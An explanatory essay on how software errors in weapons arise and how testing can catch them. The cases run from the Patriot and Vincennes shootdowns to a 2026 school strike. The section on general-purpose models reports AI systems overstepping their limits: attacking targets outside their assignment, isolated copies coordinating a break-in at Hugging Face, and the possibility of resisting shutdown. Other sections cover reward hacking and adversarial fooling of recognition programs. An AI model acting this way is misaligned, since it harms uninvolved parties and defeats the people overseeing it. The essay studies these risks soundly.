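If a Patriot's software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms over 41,000 flights. That is nearly as many as the nine real missiles, so any given alarm would have had little better than an even chance of being real. In a war with 900 enemy missiles, the same eight false alarms would be less than 1% of all alarms. Trusting the same software could therefore be reckless in the first war and sensible in the second. The board made a similar point when it said that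 the real Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which Iraq couldn't mount.

The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, which was already known from exercises to perform poorly, improving the batteries' connections to other radars, and giving operators more control. In Britain, the head of the air force's Strike Command asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The US military changed the Patriot's software and displays. The benefit of more operator control would depend on what a crew can judge in a minute.

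### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks and classifies aircraft and matches weapons to them. Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly and showed that it was climbing. But the crew reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar.

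The Navy's inquiry blamed human error under stress. Ding thinks the display made the error more likely. It showed the current altitude but had no indicator of whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare readings in their heads or on paper during a fight. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the manufacturer RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, had asked for such an indicator in the 1970s. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it.

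Another possibility is that the crew looked at data for a different aircraft. The Vincennes and a nearby ship had given the airliner different track numbers. According to a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, Aegis may have kept the other ship's number and reassigned the Vincennes's original number to a Navy plane that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who then looked up the original number would have seen the altitude of an aircraft that really was descending. A third explanation is that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

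In both the second and third explanations, operators made a mistake that a better display could have prevented. Aegis did what its programmers had written, so the code wasn't at fault, but the lack of a warning when a track number changed may count as a fault in the specification. The captain could have held fire, and a crew member could have checked the altitude again and corrected the report. Afterwards the Navy funded research on how crews make decisions under stress.

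### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm twin-barrelled anti-aircraft gun turned and fired towards its own side during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, an army training area in South Africa's Northern Cape, killing nine soldiers and wounding more than a dozen. Lin and colleagues cite the accident in their 2008 report.

Early press coverage of Lohatla suggested a computer fault and described an officer trying in vain to stop the gun. A few months later, the defence ministry blamed a mechanical failure in the system that turns the gun. The mechanical explanation is probably better supported, but the ministry had an interest in the outcome, and the dispute over responsibility continued. The evidence does not justify treating Lohatla as a clear case of deaths caused by software, as some writers do.

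The cause matters for prevention because code review will not find a weak metal part. But some precautions could have saved the soldiers whichever explanation is right, such as a solid stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the neighbouring guns.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. People chose the target and approved the attack, so any part AI played was in decision support.

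The Pentagon had published no findings by mid-October. It said its investigation was continuing, but other officials said the work had been nearly complete for months and that advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth wanted to delay the report until after the November elections. The report doesn't appear to have come out since. Everything known about its contents comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

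Those officials blamed outdated intelligence, old imagery and too much reliance on AI. The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite pictures showed a wall between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and painted playground by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others later reviewed the building but didn't update its entry.

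Some staff at Central Command expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to point out old or contradictory intelligence, but it didn't in this case. Zee News notes that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies." If Palantir is right about what it had agreed to supply, the software worked as specified, and those staff were relying on a check that it didn't include.

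CNN's sources gave a different account, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). They said the platform for preparing targets did warn that information needed rechecking, but senior officers set the warnings aside to move quickly. Much of the data was more than ten years old. Both accounts can be true, because a system could warn that an entry was old without warning that it contradicted a newer picture. However, they suggest different remedies. A better alert would help staff who received none, but officers who had already dismissed alerts might dismiss that one too.

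People could have stopped the strike at several points before launch, but Maven had helped staff cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that nobody from the teams that assess danger to civilians had reviewed the site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to CNN. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a source told Bloomberg that these had already found some anomalies.

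The only published official finding is a legal one. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

Outdated data led to civilian deaths long before AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners used maps that showed it at its former address. Software lets a staff turn more outdated entries into strikes in a day.

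### Crashes of the V-BAT

Most of the evidence on newer drones concerns whether they stay in the air. The V-BAT, made by the American company Shield AI, takes off vertically and is used mainly for reconnaissance. In 2026 Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that in 18 months crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of the roughly 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's own fleet.

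Shield AI replied that it had a strong safety record, that "operational mishaps are common" for this kind of drone, and that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. It didn't comment on the crashes in its own fleet, but said that customers had had only ten mishaps since early 2025. If the 18,000 hours cover all V-BATs, 50 losses amount to at least one for every 360 hours flown. The test fleet's loss rate must have been higher, because many of those hours were flown before the 18-month period or by customers. Test pilots push aircraft harder than customers should, so the loss rate in service could be much lower.

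None of this establishes that the software was at fault. Reuters doesn't give the causes of the crashes, and engines, wind or pilots could explain many of them. A more relevant incident happened while employees in a small Cessna were testing a new function that should have let a V-BAT drone detect and avoid other aircraft. The drone failed to detect the Cessna, which was also carrying one employee's young son, and the people flying the Cessna had to turn away themselves.

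A former Shield AI product manager, Jacob Miller, alleges that the company altered internal crash reports and told the Greek military that a drone was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. Shield AI says his claims lack merit, and no court had ruled on them when Reuters published its report. If the claims are true, even a customer who asked for the failure data would have received a misleading answer. Shield AI paused flights for several weeks in February to investigate a series of crashes.

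A presentation that Reuters reviewed also indicates that the company expects to use the same flight controls in the X-BAT, a much larger drone meant to fly beside fighter jets, so the two aircraft could share faults.

### Sorting the cases by cause

Most of the cases fit more than one category, so the table gives the error that seems to have mattered most and whatever made it worse.

| Case | Kind of error | Who could have stopped it |
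|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Coding fault, in a system running far longer than planned | The crew, by restarting the computer |
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong classification rule, with a failed IFF device and poor communications | The crew, in about a minute |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Mixture: false radar tracks and an automatic firing mode | The crew, if they had understood the mode |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Operator error, with a confusing display | The captain and crew, in about four minutes |
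| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed, probably mechanical | Perhaps nobody in time |
| Minab, 2026 | Bad data, with too much trust in software | Analysts and commanders, before launch |

The V-BAT crashes can't go into any of these categories until someone publishes their causes.

Only the Dhahran failure came from an arithmetic error that a programmer could have corrected, and even that error was harmless as long as crews used the weapon as its designers had planned. Similarly, the broad rule for recognising missiles in the Tornado case might have worked well in a war with many kinds of missile and few friendly aircraft. In both cases, the crews were fighting a different kind of war from the one the designers had planned for. Distribution shift is a similar mismatch, in which an image-recognition model is used on images that differ from those it was trained on.

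The cases in the table also suggest that operators can't be relied on to catch every error. In every case with an established cause, a person was present or had approved the target. But the crew at Dhahran didn't know anything was wrong, and the crew that shot down the Tornado saw a false warning on their screen that they were about to be hit.

### Ding's explanation: how armed forces buy software

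Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that investigators should examine how armed forces order software and how contractors write it, years before an accident. Investigators usually begin with the last few minutes before it.

Ding describes the usual method of developing software for these weapons as a "waterfall". Officials write down what the software must do, a contractor designs and builds it, and the people who will use it try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Ding thinks this leads to accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, developers don't learn how crews will really use the system, and known problems remain because it's too late to fix them.

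The cases give Ding some good evidence. Jaffe recalled that the Navy received a long specification for Aegis and came back for a single meeting of a few hours. Before the F/A-18 and Tornado were lost, testers had found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or taught crews about it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews, likewise traced their errors to decisions made years earlier. Ding adds the 2017 collision of the destroyer John S. McCain with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died after the crew lost track of which station was steering. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on design for human use. When it later surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred the mechanical controls.

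Two older schools of thought explain such accidents differently. "Normal accidents" theory holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Researchers on "high reliability organisations" reply that well-trained crews with the freedom to depart from procedure can keep such systems safe. Scharre, whose concern about large accidents draws on normal accidents theory, has used the Patriot shootdowns as an example of it. Ding accepts that the theory fits the ghost tracks fairly well, because their cause would have been hard to foresee, but doesn't accept it for the Tornado shootdown, because people had known about the risk.

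The disagreement affects which countermeasures make sense. If most accidents come from problems that someone has already noticed, armed forces should let crews try software early and pay contractors to change it. If most come from combinations that nobody could have predicted, even a good developer will miss some, and the weapon needs limits that work whatever the cause. The Patriot record supports doing both, since it contains one accident of each type.

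The Dhahran failure supports Ding's theory less well than he suggests. He writes that the Army didn't prioritize the correction because specialists doubted that anyone would run a Patriot for so long. GAO reports that engineers finished the correction within five days of receiving the Israeli data and that transport caused the delay. The specialists' false assumption explains the vague warning to crews better than it explains the delay. Closer contact with those crews would still have helped, because asking them how long they left the computer on would have exposed the danger.

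Ding contrasts these cases with Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops software in short cycles with its users. When its planning tool broke down under the number of flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team fixed it within 12 hours. But Ding acknowledges that this was flight-planning software in a single 17-day operation. His accident cases also all come from American projects that used the waterfall method. Most American military software of the period was developed that way, so the systems that had no accidents presumably were too. Showing that the method causes accidents would require comparing accident rates between systems developed in different ways, and no one has published such figures.

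### Secrecy and small numbers

The public has the best information about the Dhahran failure because auditors read the code and published their calculations. For the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board released only a summary and kept its full report classified. Its members had access to secret material but wrote that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes. Official inquiries may also leave out possible explanations. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page report on the Vincennes and none to RCA, the company that built the combat system.

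The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Armed forces have to explain the death of an ally's pilot, and an airliner can't disappear unnoticed. But when a drone hits the wrong truck behind enemy lines, there may be nobody who both knows about the mistake and wants to report it. Near misses are even less likely to become public. The known cases therefore can't show whether software errors are becoming more common, or what proportion of them people catch in time.

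A handful of accidents also doesn't give a reliable rate. Two mistaken shootdowns over Iraq are compatible with an average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 in a war of the same kind, a roughly 30-fold range, using the usual 95% range for rare, independent events. Shared software widens the range further because failures with a common cause aren't independent.

There is also no publicly investigated case of a weapon that used image recognition to choose a person or vehicle and attacked the wrong one without an operator. The older accidents show that software errors reach the battlefield and that crews often fail to stop them, but a commander can't use them to estimate how often a new drone will mistake a van for a missile launcher. For most of the weapons involved, the public doesn't know how many times they fired correctly, so even a complete list of accidents wouldn't yield an error rate.

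## Can testing find the errors before a weapon is used?

Commanders have to estimate a new weapon's error rate from tests. Tests are good at finding frequent errors but much worse at ruling out rare ones. Scharre worries most about a rare error shared by a whole fleet.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon never attacks the wrong thing in n trials. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

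When p is large, this chance is so small that the testers can reject that value of p. By convention, they reject it if the chance is below 5%. The highest failure rate they can't reject is therefore the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves n × p ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n.

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that a weapon with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such series of trials.

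| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below | Time needed at one trial every ten minutes, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7 months |

If the weapon fails once during testing, the testers need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim of a 1 in 10,000 failure rate. That standard isn't especially strict. An air-defence weapon that wrongly attacked one in 10,000 of the 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 invasion of Iraq would have shot down about four friendly aircraft, twice as many as the Patriots did.

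The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, noted that there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, its makers would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to drive that far. In *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019), Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues cite calculations that reach billions of miles, and think the same approach applies to other autonomous machines whose failures can kill.

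Weapon testers have an advantage over makers of self-driving cars because they can count wrong choices of target without firing anything, and these are probably much more common per trial than deaths are per mile driven. A camera on an unarmed drone can supply many trials in an afternoon.

Trials are evidence only about the version of the software that was tested, so strictly, changing even one line means starting them again. In practice, engineers keep some of the old evidence if they can show that the change affects only one part of the program, and they rerun a standard set of tests to check.

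Software can change quickly during testing. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA modified an F-16, the X-62A, so that AI could fly it. Over 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code. This is a reasonable way to develop an aircraft, particularly with safety pilots on board, but the flights don't count as 21 trials of one program. If a drone received new software every week, testing each version 30,000 times would require a trial about every 20 seconds.

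### An enemy who changes the conditions

The rule of three also holds only if the trials resemble the situations the weapon will meet, in the same proportions. Suppose that 95% of the vehicles in a war look like those on the test range, where the weapon never errs, and 5% carry camouflage nets that the testers never tried. If the weapon misjudges one netted vehicle in ten, its failure rate in the war is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The testers could have applied the rule correctly to 30,000 error-free trials and concluded that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000.

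An enemy makes this worse by deliberately creating the conditions in which a weapon fails. An enemy who notices the effect of nets will put them on every vehicle, or on a bus. The failure rate would then rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10, even though the weapon hadn't changed.

Repetition is another problem. A drone's camera may record 30,000 frames in a test, but if they come from 300 flights over the same few vehicles, the frames from one flight will tend to be right or wrong together. In the worst case, the 30,000 frames count as only 300 trials, and the lowest error rate the testers can claim is 1 in 100.

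Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a DARPA trial of a robot's detection system. Engineers spent six days teaching the system to recognise people by having US Marines walk around in front of it. The Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded because the system had learned only what a walking person looked like. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

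The story is an anecdote about an experimental system. Its engineers could have added somersaulting Marines to the training pictures, but the Marines would presumably have found another trick. Employing people to look for such tricks is probably the best way to find weaknesses before an enemy does. But it doesn't produce a failure rate, because the tricks a few testers try are not a random sample of those an enemy will use.

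### Simulation and formal proof

Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical. A computer can generate a million approaches to a village, with different light, traffic and weather, and run the weapon's software on each. The simulation can also include scenes that would be too dangerous to stage, such as children running between armoured vehicles. Engineers can repeat the whole set whenever the software changes.

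But a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. If they left out camouflage nets, even a million simulated trials won't show how the weapon handles them. A simulated camera may also produce clearer pictures than a real one covered in mud. Testers therefore have to compare the simulator with real trials, and the number of real trials again limits how confident they can be. A million simulated trials without a failure can rule out a failure rate above 3 in a million in the simulator, but how far that limit applies to the battlefield depends on how well the simulator matches it.

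In formal proof, engineers write down precisely what a program must do, then use mathematical logic to show that the code does it for every possible input, not just a sample. The best-known case is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose Australian developers published a proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. DARPA later used seL4 in an unmanned helicopter, and hired hackers couldn't break out of the part of the computer that seL4 isolated.

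A proof shows only that the code matches its written specification. It could guarantee that a drone never crosses a line its programmers drew along a river, but it wouldn't reveal that they had chosen the wrong river. At Dhahran, a proof could have exposed the clock error only if someone had thought to ask about runs of 100 hours.

Proof is harder to apply to neural networks, which are used for image recognition and store what they learn as large sets of numbers. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues made some progress with 45 small networks for preventing collisions between aircraft. Each network took five numbers as input, such as the other aircraft's distance and speed. The researchers proved that some safety properties held for every possible input and found inputs that violated others.

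It is hard to specify what to prove about software that recognizes objects in camera images, because nobody can define a tank as a list of permitted pixel values. Engineers can prove narrower claims, for example that changing every pixel of a particular picture by less than 1% won't change the label. Such a proof helps against some kinds of tampering, but it doesn't cover the same tank seen from behind or under a net.

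### What changes when a weapon learns

According to Colijn and Podar's *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), developers of a learned program commonly split their pictures at random, train the program on one part and test it on the rest. The test shows whether the program has merely memorised its training pictures. It can't reveal distribution shift, because both parts come from the same collection.

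Conditions can also change during a war. Colijn and Podar give the example of soldiers changing uniforms, which makes a program that recognised the old ones less accurate even though its code has no new fault. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of research on trust in autonomous weapons, likewise found that image recognition is "brittle", meaning it can fail on tasks only slightly different from those it was built for. It also found that no one can fully assure the reliability of such weapons. The review is better evidence of what specialists think than of how often the programs fail, because it classifies more than half of the works it covers as position papers.

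Measurements are scarce, but in 2021 Defense One reported an Air Force test of an experimental target-recognition program. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an angle, and it seemed to do well. They then used a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program had appeared to be right about 90% of the time, but the real figure was closer to 25%. He added that it was confident when it was wrong, so an operator couldn't have relied on its confidence scores to spot the errors.

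Bloomberg published figures in 2024 from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had been trying out the Maven targeting software. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time. The software did so about 60% of the time, and its accuracy fell to around 30% in snow. The figures cover one version in one unit's exercises, and the software has changed since.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues built the WILDS collection (2021) to measure how programs perform on data that differ from their training data, a problem called distribution shift. One of its tasks is to recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite pictures. Their standard program was trained on pictures taken before 2013 and tested on pictures from 2016 onwards. It labelled about 53% correctly worldwide, but only about 32% in Africa, the region where it did worst. A weapon's average test score can therefore hide a much higher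 error rate in the region where it will be used.

| Test | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force missile recognition | About 90% (apparent) | About 25%, with a new sensor and viewing angle |
| Maven, tanks | About 60% | About 30%, in snow |
| WILDS, land use | About 53%, worldwide | About 32%, in Africa |

None of these percentages is the chance that a weapon would attack the wrong thing. A program can miss a tank, which leaves the enemy with the tank, or mistake a tractor for a tank, which may kill a farmer. Suppose a valley holds ten tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, and a program finds nine of the tanks but also labels 1% of the civilian vehicles as tanks. It would report 19 tanks, ten of which would be civilian vehicles. Testers need to publish the two kinds of error separately, and the Air Force and Army figures don't separate them.

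### Pictures altered to deceive

A person can also alter an object so that it looks normal to people but a program mislabels it. Anish Athalye and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated this in 2018 with a 3D-printed turtle. They calculated a shell pattern intended to make a widely used recognition program label the turtle a "rifle" from almost any angle. In 100 photographs, the program labelled it a rifle 82 times and a turtle twice.

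They had full access to the program, which helped them calculate the pattern. An enemy normally wouldn't have that access, but could capture drones that crash or fail to explode with their software on board. Simpler methods may also work. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many vision programs had trouble recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

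Tests have to include enemy deception, even though it isn't a programming error, because a weapon that is easy to fool can be turned against civilians or its own side. Ordinary test pictures won't reveal this weakness, since almost no natural scene contains the kind of pattern an enemy would use to fool the weapon.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Some programs learn by trial and error, earning points for doing well. The points only approximate what the designers want, so the program may find a way to earn them that the designers would have forbidden had they thought of it. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, catching fire and colliding with other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

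Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that earns points for reducing the sound of gunfire and so begins to attack building sites and firework displays. All the scenarios in their paper are invented, and a competent developer would probably catch such a crude mistake in simulation. Subtler mistakes are harder to catch because the score goes up, which gives developers reason to think that training is succeeding.

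The best-known military example is a thought experiment that news reports presented as a real simulation. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In his account, the drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes refused permission to attack. When its trainers took away points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used. The Air Force denied running such a simulation, and Hamilton said that he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The example illustrates how a badly chosen reward could affect a drone's behaviour, but it isn't evidence about any existing drone.

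### Updates after deployment

Retraining is the obvious remedy for distribution shift, and an army at war may want to do it often. But training on a few hundred new pictures can alter every number in a neural network, and engineers then can't show that the change affects only one part of the software.

An update can make a weapon's software more accurate overall and still introduce new errors. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95% to 96% on 10,000 test pictures. It may have corrected 300 old mistakes and introduced 200 new ones. Operators who had learned that the old version confused fuel trucks with missile launchers would have to learn what the new version confuses, possibly in combat. Testers can reduce this danger by keeping a fixed set of pictures that every version must label correctly, as long as developers don't train on them.

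If a weapon keeps learning by itself in the field, nobody has tested the version that attacks. Lawyers who review new weapons rely on the test results, so they would not have assessed that version either.

### General-purpose models and assigned limits

Large general-purpose models, such as the Claude models that Anthropic declined to supply for fully autonomous weapons, take instructions in ordinary language and can use other software to carry out long tasks. If armed forces let these models direct weapons, the models would have to stay within limits such as an area or a list of permitted targets. Evidence from 2026 suggests that they don't reliably stay within limits.

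The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks. The Next Web reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests, so the figures don't describe the product that customers use. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, because a weaker model might have tried the attack and failed.

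In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 1,200 copies of its software that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages, and about 700 joined in breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). More than half of the copies took part in the break-in within a few days, which makes this real case much closer to the example of the thousand guns than to a thousand gunners who err independently. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that badly configured tests also let Anthropic's models reach real targets.

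OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests. Some researchers, including Colijn and Podar, warn that a system trained to pursue a goal might resist being shut down.

None of these models was choosing targets for a bomb, and the small recognition programs in most drones can't form plans of this kind. Testing also found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. An error that occurs in 29% of runs is easy to find, because nine trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If OpenAI lowered the rate to 1 in 10,000, it would again need 30,000 trials without the error to confirm the improvement.

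### Are accidents inevitable?

Each part of a weapon can pass its tests and still fail in combination with the others. Normal accidents theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) that tight coupling leaves no slack between the parts, so trouble in one directly affects the next. It expects at least some autonomous weapons to have both features.

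Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In Scharre's summary, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to relieve the pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

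An engineer could have tested every one of these parts, but there are too many to test in every combination. A machine with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three, without counting the different orders in which the parts could fail.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, began the study of high-reliability organisations in the 1980s. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant because these did dangerous work with very few accidents. They found that people practised constantly, several people checked the same thing, and people were rewarded for reporting their own mistakes. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing.

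The US Navy's record with submarines is good evidence for this view. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. The last was the Thresher, with 129 people on board. The Navy then set up SUBSAFE, a programme that strictly inspects everything that keeps water out or brings a submarine back to the surface. Since then it has lost one more, the Scorpion in 1968, which wasn't SUBSAFE-certified.

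Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained the record better. No nuclear weapon had gone off by accident, which seemed to support the optimists, but he found a long series of near misses, some caused by the safeguards themselves. In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American base at Thule in Greenland. It was there to watch the base's radar, so that commanders could tell whether a loss of contact with the base meant a Soviet attack. If the bomber had hit the radar and a bomb had exploded, the accident could have looked like a Soviet attack to commanders in the United States.

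Researchers on high-reliability organisations would expect a second sensor or a second checker to make an autonomous weapon safer. Perrow would expect some of that gain, but also new accidents caused by the added sensor or checker. The false track that led to the 2003 loss of the F/A-18 fits his prediction, because a single radar would not have produced it.

Perrow's theory also predicts more trouble from a large group of drones that exchange data, or from two sides' weapons reacting to each other, than from a single gun defending a ship. This seems plausible, and the trading programs of 2010 failed in a similar way. But the theory is limited as a guide to decisions, because an accident every month and an accident every thousand years are both "inevitable", and armed forces would treat them very differently. Airliners became more complex over several decades while fatal accidents per flight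 fell sharply. Scharre accepts that nuclear power and space travel also became safer after their early disasters.

The rival theory depends on conditions that autonomous weapons often lack. A carrier crew launches aircraft day after day and sees the results, whereas an army may use a new drone only in a war and may never learn what it hit. Sailors can also shout when something looks wrong, but a drone has no one aboard and its program can only follow its instructions. By its own logic, then, the theory should help less after launch. It should be more useful for work before launch, such as inspecting software, reporting near misses and deciding where to send the weapon, and for systems that stay with a trained crew, such as ship-defence guns.

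On present evidence, armed forces should plan for weapons they can't watch as though Perrow were right that some accidents are inevitable. They should also adopt the habits of the best organisations to make accidents rarer.

### The Pentagon's test office

High-reliability organisations need someone who is free to report bad news. In the US military, that is largely the job of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The army, navy and air force run most of their own tests. The office oversees those tests and reports to Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It does this independently of the officials who want to buy the weapons.

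In May 2025, Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one leader, and to end all contractor support within a week. He said the office had been doing redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff before the order. Other accounts put the cut at about three quarters, partly because the office was authorised to employ more people than it did. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126 authorised civilian posts.

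GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the results. Its table of civilian posts starts lower, at 89, and the report doesn't explain why.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programs under the office's oversight | 265 (fiscal year 2024) | 173 (fiscal year 2025) |

The number of programs fell partly for reasons other than the cuts. Military Times notes that some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight. But the list had held between 237 and 266 programs in each of the previous four years.

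Staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, some in fields they didn't know. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with unrecorded shortcomings. The office also had trouble accessing test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. GAO reported a risk and did not confirm that any faulty weapon had reached troops, but with fewer people looking for faults, the lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none did.

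Two changes at the office matter particularly for autonomous weapons. It closed its unit for emerging technologies, according to Military Times, though it set up new ones for cyber and space. It also oversees only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. In November 2025 Hegseth defended faster buying in general: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point if troops would otherwise have nothing better to fight with. The trade works less well if a fault missed for lack of testing appears in combat, because troops then face the risk that was accepted to speed up buying.

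Other GAO work suggests that speed and testing need not conflict. In its summary, GAO calls for testers to have a say when officials first plan a purchase, for repeated rounds of testing aided by detailed computer models of the weapon, and for continuing comments from users. Ding recommends much the same for software. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on test policy and partly accepted five. It rejected one, which would have had the Navy make formal agreements with users about their feedback.

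By August 2026 the office had removed its annual reports of test results, including old ones, from public access, despite a legal duty to publish them. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern has some merit, because a list of conditions in which a drone fails would help anyone trying to fool it. But outside engineers can't check a claimed error rate without knowing how many trials it is based on and where testers held them. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to Hegseth to demand an explanation.

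Congress had already shown its displeasure with the cuts. Capaccio reported for Bloomberg that lawmakers attached a statement to an $839 billion defence spending bill, praising the office for preventing the "catastrophic failure" of weapons and asking for a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. The statement had no legal force, and by May 2026 the office hadn't delivered the report. Senator Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee when Democrats take control in January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

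## What can be built into a weapon to limit an error?

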